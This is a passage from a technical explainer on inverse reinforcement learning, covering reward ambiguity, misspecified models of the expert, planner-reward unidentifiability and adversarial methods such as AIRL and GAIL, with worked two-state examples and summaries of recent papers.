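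This correction matters less than it seems, because once the observer knows the expert's policy, the prior probability of the other three has no effect. Only the distribution of weight within the feasible set matters. The equality also may not hold in the new environment, as Lazzati and Metelli acknowledge.

### Replaying the expert's actions

Their simulations use two 10 × 10 grids in which the agent can choose one of four directions or stay put. In the second grid, each directional action moves the agent the opposite way, and some runs also close off certain squares. The optimal policy for the centroid repeats the expert's recorded actions wherever it can. It closely resembles a policy that copies how often the expert took each action in each state, except that it treats all visited states as equally important.

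Repeating the expert's actions is a questionable goal when the effects of those actions have changed. Suppose the two actions in the two-state task are swapped, so that "stay" moves the agent and "move" keeps it in place. The centroid gives a reward of 1 for "move" in A and 1 for "stay" in B. A robot in B therefore chooses "stay", which takes it to A, where it chooses "move" and remains forever. Under the true reward (0, 1), it receives 0 from A, while an expert starting there would receive 9. The average of the rewards that depend only on the state, (−1/3, 1/3), sends the robot to B. In this example, the assumption about what a reward may depend on made more difference than the averaging.

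The simulations do not test for this, because they compare the centroid's policy with another kind of imitation, not with the behaviour of an expert whose reward is known. Lazzati and Metelli mention that Fu, Luo and Levine considered the reward log π(a | s) in 2017 and found that it could cause errors in new environments, but they argue that, without further assumptions, it still minimises the average error.

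### How much data the set needs

To compute the centroid for a deterministic expert, an observer needs to see each state on the expert's route only once. Lazzati and Metelli prove that

log(m/δ)/p

traces are enough to find it exactly with probability 1 − δ, where m is the number of states that the expert visits and p is the chance that a trace includes the rarest of them. The traces must be at least as long as the number of states in the task. With ten states, a p of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to 53 traces.

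A noisy expert requires far more traces, because the observer has to estimate how often it takes its rarest actions. With the same ten states and five actions, and no action rarer than 5%, their guarantee requires about 880,000 traces to get every log π(a | s) right to within 0.5. This is a worst-case figure, but it shows how much the earlier, smaller requirement depended on assuming that the expert never errs.

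That assumption is also fragile. The algorithm for deterministic experts gives a reward of 1 to every recorded action, so a single recorded mistake in A again makes the robot indifferent between staying there and going to B.

When the states and actions are continuous, even writing down the set is difficult. *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* describes it with costs in place of rewards. A cost function fits the expert exactly when there is a function u for which

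u(s) ≤ cost(s, a) + γ × (average u of the next state)

for every state and action, with equality wherever the expert acts. These conditions are linear in the cost and in u, but there are infinitely many of them. The method restricts both functions to combinations of a fixed list of features and checks the conditions at randomly chosen points. The paper then bounds how many points the method needs for a given accuracy.

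The method also needs a linear normalisation constraint to exclude trivial solutions. In the two-state task, the constraint could be y − x = 1, which excludes every constant reward but keeps both (0, 1) and (−5, −4).

### Choosing the next environment

Observing new behaviour can shrink the set of rewards that fit. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) divides the ambiguity into two parts. Representational ambiguity consists of the scale of the reward, any constant added to it, and the constant rewards that fit all behaviour. No experiment can remove it, and Amin and Singh regard it as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. Experimental ambiguity remains only because the expert has not yet faced a situation in which two candidate rewards would lead to different behaviour.

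If the reward depends only on the state and the experimenter can build any environment, a few experiments remove almost all of the second kind. The experimenter first pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay or switch to the partner state. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and a similar search finds the worst. Then, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there for ever and a gamble that sends it permanently to the worst state with probability p or to the best with probability 1 − p. The experimenter adjusts p to find where the agent switches from one option to the other. If that happens at p = 0.3, the state has a reward of 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1.

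For 100 states and a precision of 0.01, the procedure needs about 21 environments: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to place all the others at once. The gambles measure the trade-offs that a ranking of states leaves out. Apart from scale and offset, the numbers in a reward are therefore not arbitrary. Suitable behaviour can reveal them, but only if the agent acts optimally in every environment and its reward stays the same throughout.

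Because real experimenters have less freedom, Amin and Singh also tested a greedy method that chooses each environment from a limited supply, picking the one with the largest guaranteed reduction in the volume of the feasible set. In the two-state task with rewards from −1 to 1, the original behaviour rules out half of the square. If the experimenter then blocks the way to B and offers an exit with a reward of 0, seeing the expert leave A rules out only a quarter of what remains. An exit with a reward of −0.41 per step would rule out half of the remaining triangle whatever the expert does.

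Their simulations used 10 × 10 mazes in which the experimenter could place walls. One random square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. After each maze, the learner saw the agent's complete policy, then used a version of the linear programme of 2000 to pick a reward from those that still fitted. The error was the largest mistake in the reward of any one square, averaged over 20 simulations.

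With a single maze, the error was more than 5, even for the best of a hundred random mazes and ten values of λ. After 25 rounds, the greedy method had an error of 0.27, while the best method that ignored earlier results when choosing mazes had an error of 0.97. The greedy method reached an error of about 0.97 in 16 rounds. That is nearly the whole reward of a minor square, so a learner could still miss one. With an error of 0.27, the learner can tell a minor square from an empty one.

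Amin and Singh also varied λ, which was 0.5 in the main experiment. When λ was close to 1, the programme began to return a reward of zero and the results broke down. Much smaller values gave results similar to the main ones. With many environments, the constraints largely determine the reward, so the penalty has little effect unless it is large enough to make the reward zero.

### Telling the robot what matters

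Talking to an expert is often easier than rebuilding its surroundings. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) uses instructions to remove irrelevant quantities from the reward. A robot arm carries a mug past a table, a laptop and a person, and 19 numbers describe the scene. If a demonstration curves around the laptop and towards the person, the arm may have been avoiding the laptop, approaching the person or following a curve. Given the instruction "Stay away from the laptop", a language model marks which of the 19 numbers matter.

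The reward is a neural network, trained with the maximum entropy objective plus a penalty. The penalty is high if adding random noise to a number marked as irrelevant changes the reward. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting those numbers, but this worked badly when the language model made mistakes, because the network could not recover the deleted information.

They tested the method in simulation on preferences over five features, such as the distance to the laptop and the angle of the mug. The learned reward had to predict which of two trajectories a simulated person would prefer. A comparison model that received the instruction as an extra input, but with no relevant numbers marked, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well. The simulated people gave every feature a weight of +1, −1 or 0, so this test did not examine trade-offs between features of unequal importance.

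Instructions can be ambiguous too. For a command like "Stay away", a second language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path and suggests what the person might have meant. Across six simple preferences, its suggestions included the right meaning 76% of the time. Of the numbers marked as relevant, 53% were relevant with the vague commands, 71% with the clarified ones, and 79% with commands that were clear from the start.

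Two experts guided a real robot arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Hwang and colleagues measured regret, the gap in true reward between the best available trajectory and the one that the learned reward selected. With the language model's markings, regret was 45% lower than the comparison model's, and with perfect markings it was 59% lower. In the two-state task, a marking would indicate that only B matters, which fixes x at 0 but leaves y anywhere from 0 to the upper bound.

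### Asking about what is missing

An instruction helps only if the person thinks to mention the right thing. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, have the robot ask instead. They consider someone who concentrates on keeping a cup upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have found it too hard to attend to everything at once. Their model gives a trajectory τ a probability proportional to

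exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ))

where φ_i is the total of feature i, θ_i is its weight in the reward, and β_i is the attention that the person gave it. The demonstrations reveal only the product β_i θ_i. If it is near zero, either factor could be the reason.

The method looks for features that vary widely across demonstrations and compares that variation with simulated examples in which the demonstrator attends to or neglects a feature. It uses a language model to discard features that are unlikely to matter to anyone. It then names the uncertain feature and asks for new demonstrations that take it into account. When it learns the reward, it uses the new demonstrations for that feature and the original ones for the rest.

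In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, targeted requests beat requests about random features, whichever of the four features the simulated person had neglected. Merker and colleagues then asked twelve people to teach a real robot arm under three conditions. In the first, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In the second, it showed what it had learned before asking, and in the third, it named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure that it always named the right feature, so this part tested the effect of the question, not the robot's ability to detect which feature to ask about.

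Naming the feature raised the true reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by 0.021, on a scale from the worst test trajectory to the best. The reward fell by 0.018 when the robot simply asked for demonstrations and by 0.016 when it showed its behaviour first. But only the demonstrations that followed a named feature received the special weighting. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Without the weighting, even the demonstrations about the named feature lowered the reward by 0.017.

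Most of the measured gain therefore seems to come from knowing which demonstrations to trust on which feature. That trust needs justifying, because people who had only watched the robot's behaviour often misidentified the feature it had failed to learn. Teaching did not feel easier, though. Participants reported about the same workload in all three conditions, and as many preferred watching the robot first as preferred being told what it was unsure about.

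## When the expert does not plan as the algorithm assumes

Merker and colleagues could try to distinguish inattention from indifference only because they had a formula for how attention affects behaviour. All reward inference needs a behavioural model of this kind. The observer runs the model backwards, from the policy to a reward that would produce it. If the expert plans differently from the model, the inferred reward can be wrong even with unlimited recordings.

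### Three models of an expert

Most methods assume one of three models of the expert. The linear programme of 2000 assumes an optimal expert. Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert, whose action probabilities are exponential in Q*. Maximum entropy methods assume a soft-optimal expert.

The last two models give the same probabilities in the two-state task, but they differ in how the expert plans. A Boltzmann-rational expert makes mistakes now but plans as if it will make none later, whereas a soft-optimal expert values having many options later.

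Suppose a driver can take a direct road or drive to a junction with ten onward roads, and a trip by any of the ten is worth 0.5 less than a trip by the direct road. With a noise level of 1 and no discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver takes the direct road 62% of the time. A soft-optimal driver takes it 14% of the time, because each of the ten worse routes gets its own share of the trips. An observer who watches the soft-optimal driver but assumes Boltzmann rationality concludes that the roads beyond the junction are better than the direct road by 1.8.

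### Which wrong models are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, define what it means for an observer to get away with a wrong model. They write a behavioural model as a function from rewards to policies. The expert has the true reward R* and behaves according to g, so the observer sees the policy g(R*). The observer assumes the model f and, given unlimited data, settles on some reward R with f(R) = g(R*). The model f is ε-robust to g if four conditions hold:

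1. Whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
2. Whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the distance between R₁ and R₂ is at most ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward.

The first condition matters most because it limits how far the inferred reward can be from the true one. The second excludes models that would leave the reward too ambiguous even if they were right. The third ensures that some reward always fits, and the fourth only ensures that the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate use a STARC distance scaled from 0, when two rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated rewards are about 0.5 apart.

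The optimal model fails the second condition for any small ε, except in trivial tasks, because two rewards can agree on the best policy and disagree about all the others. For the other two models, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when

g(R) = f(t(R)) for every reward R

where t is some rule that moves no reward by more than ε. In other words, the expert must always behave as the assumed model would if its reward were slightly different. Shaping and rescaling the reward are free, and any other change must be small, at most about 2ε times the size of the reward after standardisation. (The 2024 paper has ε here, a slip that Skalse corrects in the longer treatment.) This is a complete answer, but it is close to a restatement of the question, and Skalse and Abate themselves call it opaque.

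An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), gives more usable results. It counts an inferred reward as either right or wrong, by one of two standards. Under the strict standard, the inferred reward must rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. For the Boltzmann-rational and soft-optimal models, the noise level is the only assumption that can be wrong while still meeting this standard, because an error in it only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant.

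Under the looser standard, the inferred reward only needs to have the same optimal policies as the true reward. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates any expert that takes every action with some probability and the best actions most often. Suppose an expert chooses once among three prizes worth 0, 1 and 10, and takes the best 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. The observer correctly infers that the third prize is the best, but wrongly infers that the first two are equal. If the third prize runs out, a robot with the inferred reward has no reason to prefer the prize worth 1 to the prize worth 0. The optimal model tolerates no errors even by this standard, because a single mistake can change the observer's conclusion.

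### An expert less patient than the observer thinks

The discount factor is also part of the behavioural model, and researchers often choose it for convenience. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 can take prize a now or prize b, worth three times as much, two steps later. The agent takes a, because the delay reduces the value of b to 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 times that of a. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that 0.99² × b is at most a, so b is worth at most about 1.02a. A robot that relies on this estimate may well choose a even when both prizes are available at once.

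Noisy behaviour gives the observer a definite estimate, but the estimate is still wrong. If a is worth 1, b is worth 3 and the noise level is 1, a soft-optimal agent takes a 56% of the time. An observer who knows that a is worth 1 and assumes a discount factor of 0.99 infers that b is worth 0.77. Inferring a ranking instead of numbers would not help, because the observer would still rank a above b.

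In this example, the error in the estimate shrinks as the assumed discount factor gets closer to the true one. An observer who assumes 0.51 estimates b at 2.88, which is close to the true value. But Skalse and Abate prove that this is not guaranteed. Potential shaping does not affect the predictions of any of the three standard models. A model with this property is not ε-robust to a wrong discount factor for any ε below 0.5, however slightly wrong the discount factor is, as long as actions make some difference to what happens next.

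The reason is that shaping cancels only at the discount factor it was designed for. In the two-state task, suppose that the reward is 0 for staying in A, −90 for moving to B, 11 for each step of staying in B, and 101 for leaving B. This is the reward (0, 1) with shaping from a potential of −100 in B.

| Discount factor | Going from A to B and staying | Staying in A | Staying in B | Leaving B and staying in A |
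|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9 | 0 | 110 | 101 |
| 0.89 | −1 | 0 | 100 | 101 |

An expert with a discount factor of 0.9 goes to B and stays there, exactly as it would with the reward (0, 1). An observer who assumes 0.89 infers a reward that makes B the better place at 0.89. But the true reward makes A better at 0.89, so the two rewards rank all policies in opposite orders and their distance is 1. Comparing the rewards at 0.9 does not solve the problem, because the observer may have picked a reward that fits the behaviour but has the same kind of cancellation at 0.89. Skalse and Abate explain their theorem with a similar three-state example.

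This makes precise their warning that "very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors". However small the mistake in the discount factor, there is a true reward and another reward fitting the behaviour that are at least about as far apart as unrelated rewards. The theorem describes the worst case and gives no estimate of how often such pairs occur. The pairs also become more extreme as the mistake shrinks. To reverse the behaviour in the two-state task, the penalty for entering B must exceed about 80 when the discount factor is wrong by 0.01 and about 809 when it is wrong by 0.001, although going to B is worth only 9 in both cases.

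Only numerical rewards allow large amounts that nearly cancel, and a designer who can limit their size can exclude the worst pairs. But such amounts also arise in ordinary decisions. Anybody who buys a house or trains as a doctor gives up a lot now for a slightly larger benefit later, and a small error about that person's patience can reverse the conclusion about whether the benefit was worth it. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the allowed rewards might weaken their negative results, provided the true reward is still allowed. For instance, if rewards in the two-state task depend only on the state, a wrong discount factor changes the size of the estimated gap y − x but never its sign.

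### Slippery floors and nearly indifferent experts

A second theorem covers wrong transition probabilities, whether the observer or the expert is mistaken about them. When an action has several possible outcomes, the expert's choice depends only on the average reward over those outcomes. Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a slippery grid, where a step to the right lands with equal probability on the square to the right, the one above it or the one below it. Steps in the other directions work the same way.

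One reward that fits their description gives 1 for any movement to the right, diagonal or straight, and −1 for any movement to the left. Another gives −1 for landing straight to the right and 2 for landing diagonally to the right, with the signs reversed on the left. Both average 1 for choosing "right", −1 for "left" and 0 for "up" or "down", so the expert behaves the same way under both. On a dry floor, where every step is straight, going right earns more under the first reward and going left earns more under the second. An observer who assumes a dry floor can't recover a reward that depends on the diagonals. Skalse and Abate prove that, as with the discount factor, no error in the transition probabilities is small enough to be safe, even if it affects only one action in one state.

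A third result concerns small errors in the observed policy, which are unavoidable with finite recordings. A model is robust to such errors exactly when rewards that are far apart always lead to clearly different policies, and Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model has this property. For example, the rewards (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) rank policies in opposite orders, yet with a noise level of 1, a soft-optimal expert chooses B 50.2% of the time under the first reward and 49.8% under the second. An observer would need about 50,000 recorded choices just to reduce the standard error to the difference between either rate and 50%.

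Fixing the size of the reward does not solve this, because adding a constant to both values makes the reward larger without changing the difference between them. The rewards (1, 1.01) and (1.01, 1) are over a hundred times as large and just as hard to tell apart. Assuming that the expert has a clear preference does help. If x and y differ by at least 1, the expert chooses B at least 71% of the time or at most 29%, and a small error cannot confuse the two cases. The theorem is therefore less alarming than it sounds for such an expert. If the expert barely cares, mistaking its wishes also does it little harm by its own standards, although the mistake counts in full under the STARC distance, which ignores scale.

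### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan asked the same question two years earlier, in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They describe the reward by a list of parameters θ and measure the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters. They measure the error in the model of the expert by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the expert's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio of the expert's probability for the action to the model's.

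Hong and colleagues start with a negative result. For continuous actions, any assumed model and any set of recordings, they construct an expert whose probabilities are arbitrarily close to the model's, but for which the squared error in the inferred θ is more than half of the largest possible. In their example, the expert picks a number between 0 and 1. A θ near 0 favours low numbers and a θ near 1 favours high ones. The expert has a θ near 0 but greatly overrates a tiny interval around 1. If the only recorded choice is 1, the observer infers a θ near 1. The interval can be so narrow that overrating it barely affects the divergence between the expert and the model. They consider such a case unlikely in practice, since the expert's deviation from the model has to coincide with the recorded actions.

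Their main result excludes such experts with two assumptions. The first is that a single θ fits the data best. The second is strong log-concavity, which requires the log-probability of every action, as a function of θ, to curve downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Under these assumptions, the expected squared error is at most

(2/c) × (average divergence in the states that the expert visits)

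Suppose the data are unlimited, and let θ* be the true parameters and θ̃ the ones that make the expert's actions most probable under the assumed model. Because of the curvature, moving from θ̃ to θ* lowers the average log-probability of those actions by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖². This drop is at most the divergence at θ*, because no model can give the expert's actions a higher average log-probability than the expert's own probabilities do.

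Suppose the two-state task has a single parameter, the gap y − x, and its true value is 1. The assumed model predicts that the expert chooses B 71% of the time, but the expert chooses it 80% of the time. The observer infers a gap of 1.54, so the squared error is 0.29. The divergence is 0.021. If gaps can lie anywhere between −2 and 2, c is 0.099 and the bound is 0.42, which is reasonably tight. If gaps can be as large as 5 in either direction, c falls to 0.009 and the bound rises to 4.7, because the log-probability is almost flat for very consistent experts.

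Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor can cause. For k actions and rewards no larger than R_max, it is at most

2k R_max |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where γ̃ is the assumed factor and γ* is the expert's. This shrinks in proportion to the mistake, but it can be very loose. For the reward (0, 1) and factors of 0.89 and 0.9, the bound is 3.6 and the actual divergence is about 0.00001.

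Log-concavity is also a stronger condition than it looks. It fails if an action stops being optimal as a reward rises and then becomes optimal again. Hong and colleagues found an example in a 3 × 3 grid, where going up is optimal only when θ is below 4 or above 6.

### Ten people and a lunar lander

Hong and colleagues tested whether ordinary biases cause smaller errors than the worst case. In three small gridworlds, the expert could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or risk a route past lava to a goal worth 3. The observer knew everything except the value of the goal. The researchers made the expert underestimate how often it would slip, or made it too impatient, and varied the strength of the bias. With both biases, small divergences led to small errors in the estimated value of the goal.

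They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's position, and the simulated experts either misjudged their engines' power or had not finished learning to play.

Hong and colleagues recorded ten people playing a simplified version of the game and trained a policy to imitate the pooled recordings. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so an observer who took them for experts would infer the wrong position for the pad. Hong and colleagues then mixed the near-optimal model with the imitation policy in different proportions. The error in the pad's inferred position shrank as the share of the imitation policy increased.

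This is weaker support than it seems. The researchers improved the model by blending in the policy it was supposed to predict, whereas psychologists' successive theories of human error need not approach the truth in a straight line. Each experiment also had only one unknown number, so two very different rewards were unlikely to fit the same behaviour. Skalse cites a broader study by Chan and colleagues, which used several models from behavioural psychology. It also found smaller errors with more accurate models, although the errors from a wrong model could be large.

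### Why the two papers disagree

The two sets of theorems do not contradict each other, partly because they use different distances. Confusing (0, 0.01) with (0.01, 0) is a squared error of 0.0002 for Hong and colleagues but the largest possible error for Skalse and Abate. Hong and colleagues list better measures as future work.

The assumption of a single best θ matters more. Hong and colleagues set ambiguity aside as a separate issue. But the counterexamples for a wrong discount factor and for a slippery floor depend on it, because they use pairs of rewards that fit the same behaviour under one assumption and different behaviour under another. When only one θ can fit, no such pairs exist. Finally, Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, while the bound of Hong and colleagues concerns the expert's actual reward and an average over recordings.

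Which result applies depends on how many free parameters the reward has. A designer estimating the position of a landing pad, or the weights of a few well-chosen features, can reasonably hope that a better model of the expert will give a better reward. If the reward has a separate number for every state and action, the assumption of a single best fit is false, and the pessimistic theorems apply.

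### Learning the reward and the planner together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot learn both the expert's reward and how the expert plans from the same recordings without further assumptions. They call the step from reward to behaviour a planner. Any reward can be paired with a planner that reproduces the expert's policy, because one possible planner produces that policy whatever the reward is.

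In the two-state task, at least four pairs explain an expert that goes to B and stays there:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does as well as possible | (0, 1) |
| Does as badly as possible | (0, −1) |
| Always goes to B | (0, 0) |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for the expert's action, 0 for any other |

Lazzati and Metelli obtained the last reward by averaging. Observing the expert in more environments will not distinguish the first two pairs, because an agent that seeks the worst outcome under a negated reward makes the same choices everywhere as one that seeks the best outcome under the original. This ambiguity does not depend on numbers either, since an observer could turn a ranking upside down and assume that the expert aims for the bottom.

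Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation, does not identify the person's true reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so adding one instruction to a program for any fitting pair turns it into a program for the policy. This means no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The third and fourth pairs can be described with the policy and a line or two of code, so they are among the simplest. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes only a line or two, so a person's true reward and its exact opposite are about equally simple.

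Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than these degenerate ones. It would have to specify, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so the account would depend on whose judgement it followed. They acknowledge that this claim about complexity is a conjecture. The main conclusion doesn't depend on it, because even if the realistic account were as simple as the degenerate ones, simplicity would give no reason to choose it.

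One objection is that a program's length depends on the programming language, and some languages make the realistic pair very short. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this but reply that such a language would have to be contrived, with the answer built in. Another reply is to restrict the planner. They see "no reason for despair", because many options lie between assuming a fixed model and assuming nothing. People routinely agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that did not come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a few will be enough.

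It may also help to learn the planner and the reward separately. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019 and, according to Skalse, concluded that it faces significant practical difficulties. In the simple case of the two prizes, the observer could offer the agent money in varying amounts and after varying delays before interpreting its choice of prize. If the agent is indifferent between 1 now and 4 two steps later, its discount factor is 0.5. If it takes prize a 56% of the time, the observer can use that factor to work out that prize b is worth 3. This assumes that the agent is as patient about prizes as it is about money, and that it wants more money rather than less. No choice the agent makes can confirm the second assumption, because an agent that wanted less money and planned as badly as possible would make the same choices.

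## Neural-network rewards for people crossing a road

An experimenter can offer someone a choice between sums of money at different delays, but can't do this with a pedestrian who has a fraction of a second to decide whether to step in front of a car. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) instead uses recordings of 52 people steering a pedestrian across simulated roads. Each situation consists of 113 numbers, such as the time left and the distances of nearby cars. Nobody can list a reward for every possible situation, so a neural network, a formula with many adjustable weights, computes the reward. The learning algorithm isn't given the transition probabilities, so it can only try actions in the simulator.

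Their method is a variant of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which Fu, Luo and Levine introduced in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

### A classifier whose score becomes the reward

AIRL trains a policy and a classifier, called the discriminator, against each other. Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the simulator and produces its own traces.
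2. The discriminator learns to separate the expert's steps from the policy's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert.
3. The algorithm gives each of the policy's steps the reward log D − log(1 − D), which is positive if the step looks more like the expert's.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning method updates the policy to earn more of this reward.

The discriminator has a particular form:

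D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The algorithm already has π(a | s), the current policy's probability of the action, so the network only has to learn f. Substituting this formula into the reward in step 3 gives f(s, a) − log π(a | s). Over a whole trace, the second term adds up to an entropy bonus, so the policy moves towards the soft-optimal policy for the reward f.

In the two-state task, a soft-optimal expert with rewards (0, 1) chooses B 71% of the time. If the policy starts by choosing B half the time, and the discriminator compares equal numbers of steps from each state, the best possible D is 0.71/(0.71 + 0.50) = 0.59 for choosing B and 0.37 for choosing A. The rewards are then 0.35 and −0.55, so the policy shifts towards B. Once it also chooses B 71% of the time, D is 0.5 for every step and both rewards are zero, but f is still −0.34 for choosing B and −1.24 for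 choosing A.

These are the logarithms of the expert's probabilities, which Rawat and Rust called a trivial estimator. An analyst could have computed them from the recordings without any game.

### Imitation without a reusable reward

Ho and Ermon's *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), usually shortened to GAIL, introduced the same alternation a year earlier, but with no special form for the discriminator. The survey *Imitation Learning* (2021) gives its objective as

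min over π, max over D: E_policy[log D(s, a)] + E_expert[log(1 − D(s, a))]

where D is now the probability that a step came from the policy. The survey adds that GAIL also includes an entropy term.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere when the policy matches the expert. Fu and colleagues point out that this constant output is unsuitable as a reward. In the two-state task, a GAIL discriminator could provide the same training signal as AIRL's, but it has no separate f to keep after training. GAIL's useful output is the policy, which may be all an engineer needs if the environment stays the same.

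### Separating the reward from the shaping

To get a reward that also works in a changed environment, Fu and colleagues split f into two networks:

f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Here s′ is the next state, g is the reward, and the other two terms have the form of potential shaping. After training, the engineer keeps g and discards h.

In the two-state task, g gives 0 for A and 1 for B, and h gives the soft values of the two states, 12.41 for A and 13.41 for B. For the step from A to B, f is then 0 + 0.9 × 13.41 − 12.41 = −0.34, as before, and f is also correct for the other steps. So g has recovered the true reward, although g plus a constant would fit just as well.

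Fu and colleagues prove that g equals the true reward plus a constant if the outcome of every action is certain, the true reward and g both depend only on the state, and a chain of links connects all the states. The night watchman's building did not meet the last condition. If g can also depend on the action, it can include the shaping, and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also assumes the best possible discriminator and policy, and does not show that training will find them.

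Their experiments support the theory. In random tasks with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant. When they changed the transition probabilities, a policy trained on this reward was optimal, while one trained on an action-dependent reward did only slightly better than acting at random.

They also trained a simulated four-legged "ant" to run, then disabled and shrank two of its legs. A new policy trained on the state-only reward learned to crawl and scored 130, against 316 for a policy trained on the true reward. The policy GAIL had learned before the change scored −59 and did not move forward.

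Restricting the reward to depend only on the state worsens imitation when the environment stays the same. On a running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an action-dependent reward and 892 with a state-only one, while the expert scored 1,811. An engineer may therefore have to choose between imitating the expert well now and having a reward that transfers to a changed environment later.

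### Why the game is hard to train

The maximum entropy method maximises a single function, which is concave under the conditions given earlier. AIRL instead trains a policy and a discriminator, and each update to one changes the other's objective.

A toy version shows how training can fail to settle. Suppose the discriminator is one number w, a bonus for choosing B, and the policy is one number p, its probability of choosing B. In each round, w changes by half of 0.71 − p, and then p changes by half of the new w. If p starts at 0.5 and w at 0, p climbs past 0.71 to about 0.92, falls back to about 0.49, and keeps swinging. AIRL's entropy bonus would damp these swings, but this is not guaranteed in general when the discriminator and policy are both neural networks.

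It is also difficult to tell how training is going, because a discriminator that is right only half the time can mean either that the imitation is perfect or that the discriminator is bad. Kim and colleagues ran into this problem with Option-GAIL, a version of GAIL that switches between several sub-policies. On their driving task, its discriminator ended with a median accuracy of 55%, closer to chance than GAIL's 66%, yet Option-GAIL predicted only 17% of the drivers' actions, against GAIL's 61%. The researchers think the likely cause is that they split a very small discriminator between four sub-policies.

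The scale of the reward also changes during training. In the two-state example, the rewards for choosing B and A shrink from 0.35 and −0.55 to zero as the policy improves, so value estimates from earlier rounds go out of date. Fu and colleagues note that deep reinforcement learning is often sensitive to the size of rewards. Kim and colleagues therefore normalise the learned rewards before each policy update.

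The researchers then add a fixed reward at the end of each episode, based on the task rather than the participants' behaviour. In the road-crossing task, this reward is up to 100 for getting across, depending on the time left, between −10 and −100 for a collision, and −10 for running out of time. Its weight relative to the learned reward depends on the normalisation. The policy may therefore avoid cars partly because of the added collision penalty, and the learned reward may not capture all of the participants' aversion to being hit.

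Local optima are another problem, since neither network gives a concave objective. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that even with plenty of demonstrations, AIRL performed poorly on variants of common simulated robot tasks that have several distinct kinds of good behaviour. They suspect a version of mode collapse, a failure of adversarial training in which a generator produces only some of the kinds of example it should.

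Another difficulty is the amount of computation the inner loop needs, which *Sample-Efficient Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial Nets* (2018) lists among the shortcomings of IRL. AIRL shortens the loop by improving the previous policy a little in each round instead of solving the problem from scratch, but this makes the direction of the reward update inexact. Fu and colleagues show that the discriminator's gradient matches that of the maximum causal entropy method when the policy is optimal for the current f, which is rarely true midway through training.

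The policy still has to explore. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row between two actions, a random policy completes it about once in 1,000 attempts, and until then it has no experience of the later stages. Kim and colleagues ran 20,000 rounds for each pedestrian, with 512 simulated steps per round. Their full method took up to 75 hours per participant on an ordinary processor.

### How far ahead people look

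Standard AIRL assumes that people consider the whole future but discount distant rewards. Kim and colleagues argue that people look only a limited distance ahead, and that the distance depends on the situation. Their proposal changes the behavioural model, and the previous section showed that such a change can alter the inferred reward.

The study tested the idea on two games. In the first, 52 pedestrians had 30 seconds to cross a series of roads, and could wait or move in four directions. In the second, 47 drivers overtook other cars on a three-lane road and scored more for driving faster. About 72% of the drivers' episodes ended in a crash.

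For each participant, the method learns one reward network and four policies. The pedestrian policies add up the learned reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and the driver policies over 12 to 24 steps (2.4 to 4.8 seconds). Each policy has its own critic, a network that estimates the value of what comes after those steps. A router network then learns to weight the four policies in each situation so that their mixture best predicts the participant's actions.

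Kim and colleagues show that if the critics were exact, every depth would give the same training signal on average. Depth therefore determines how much a policy relies on observed rewards instead of a critic's imperfect estimate, which is not quite the same as how far ahead a person looks.

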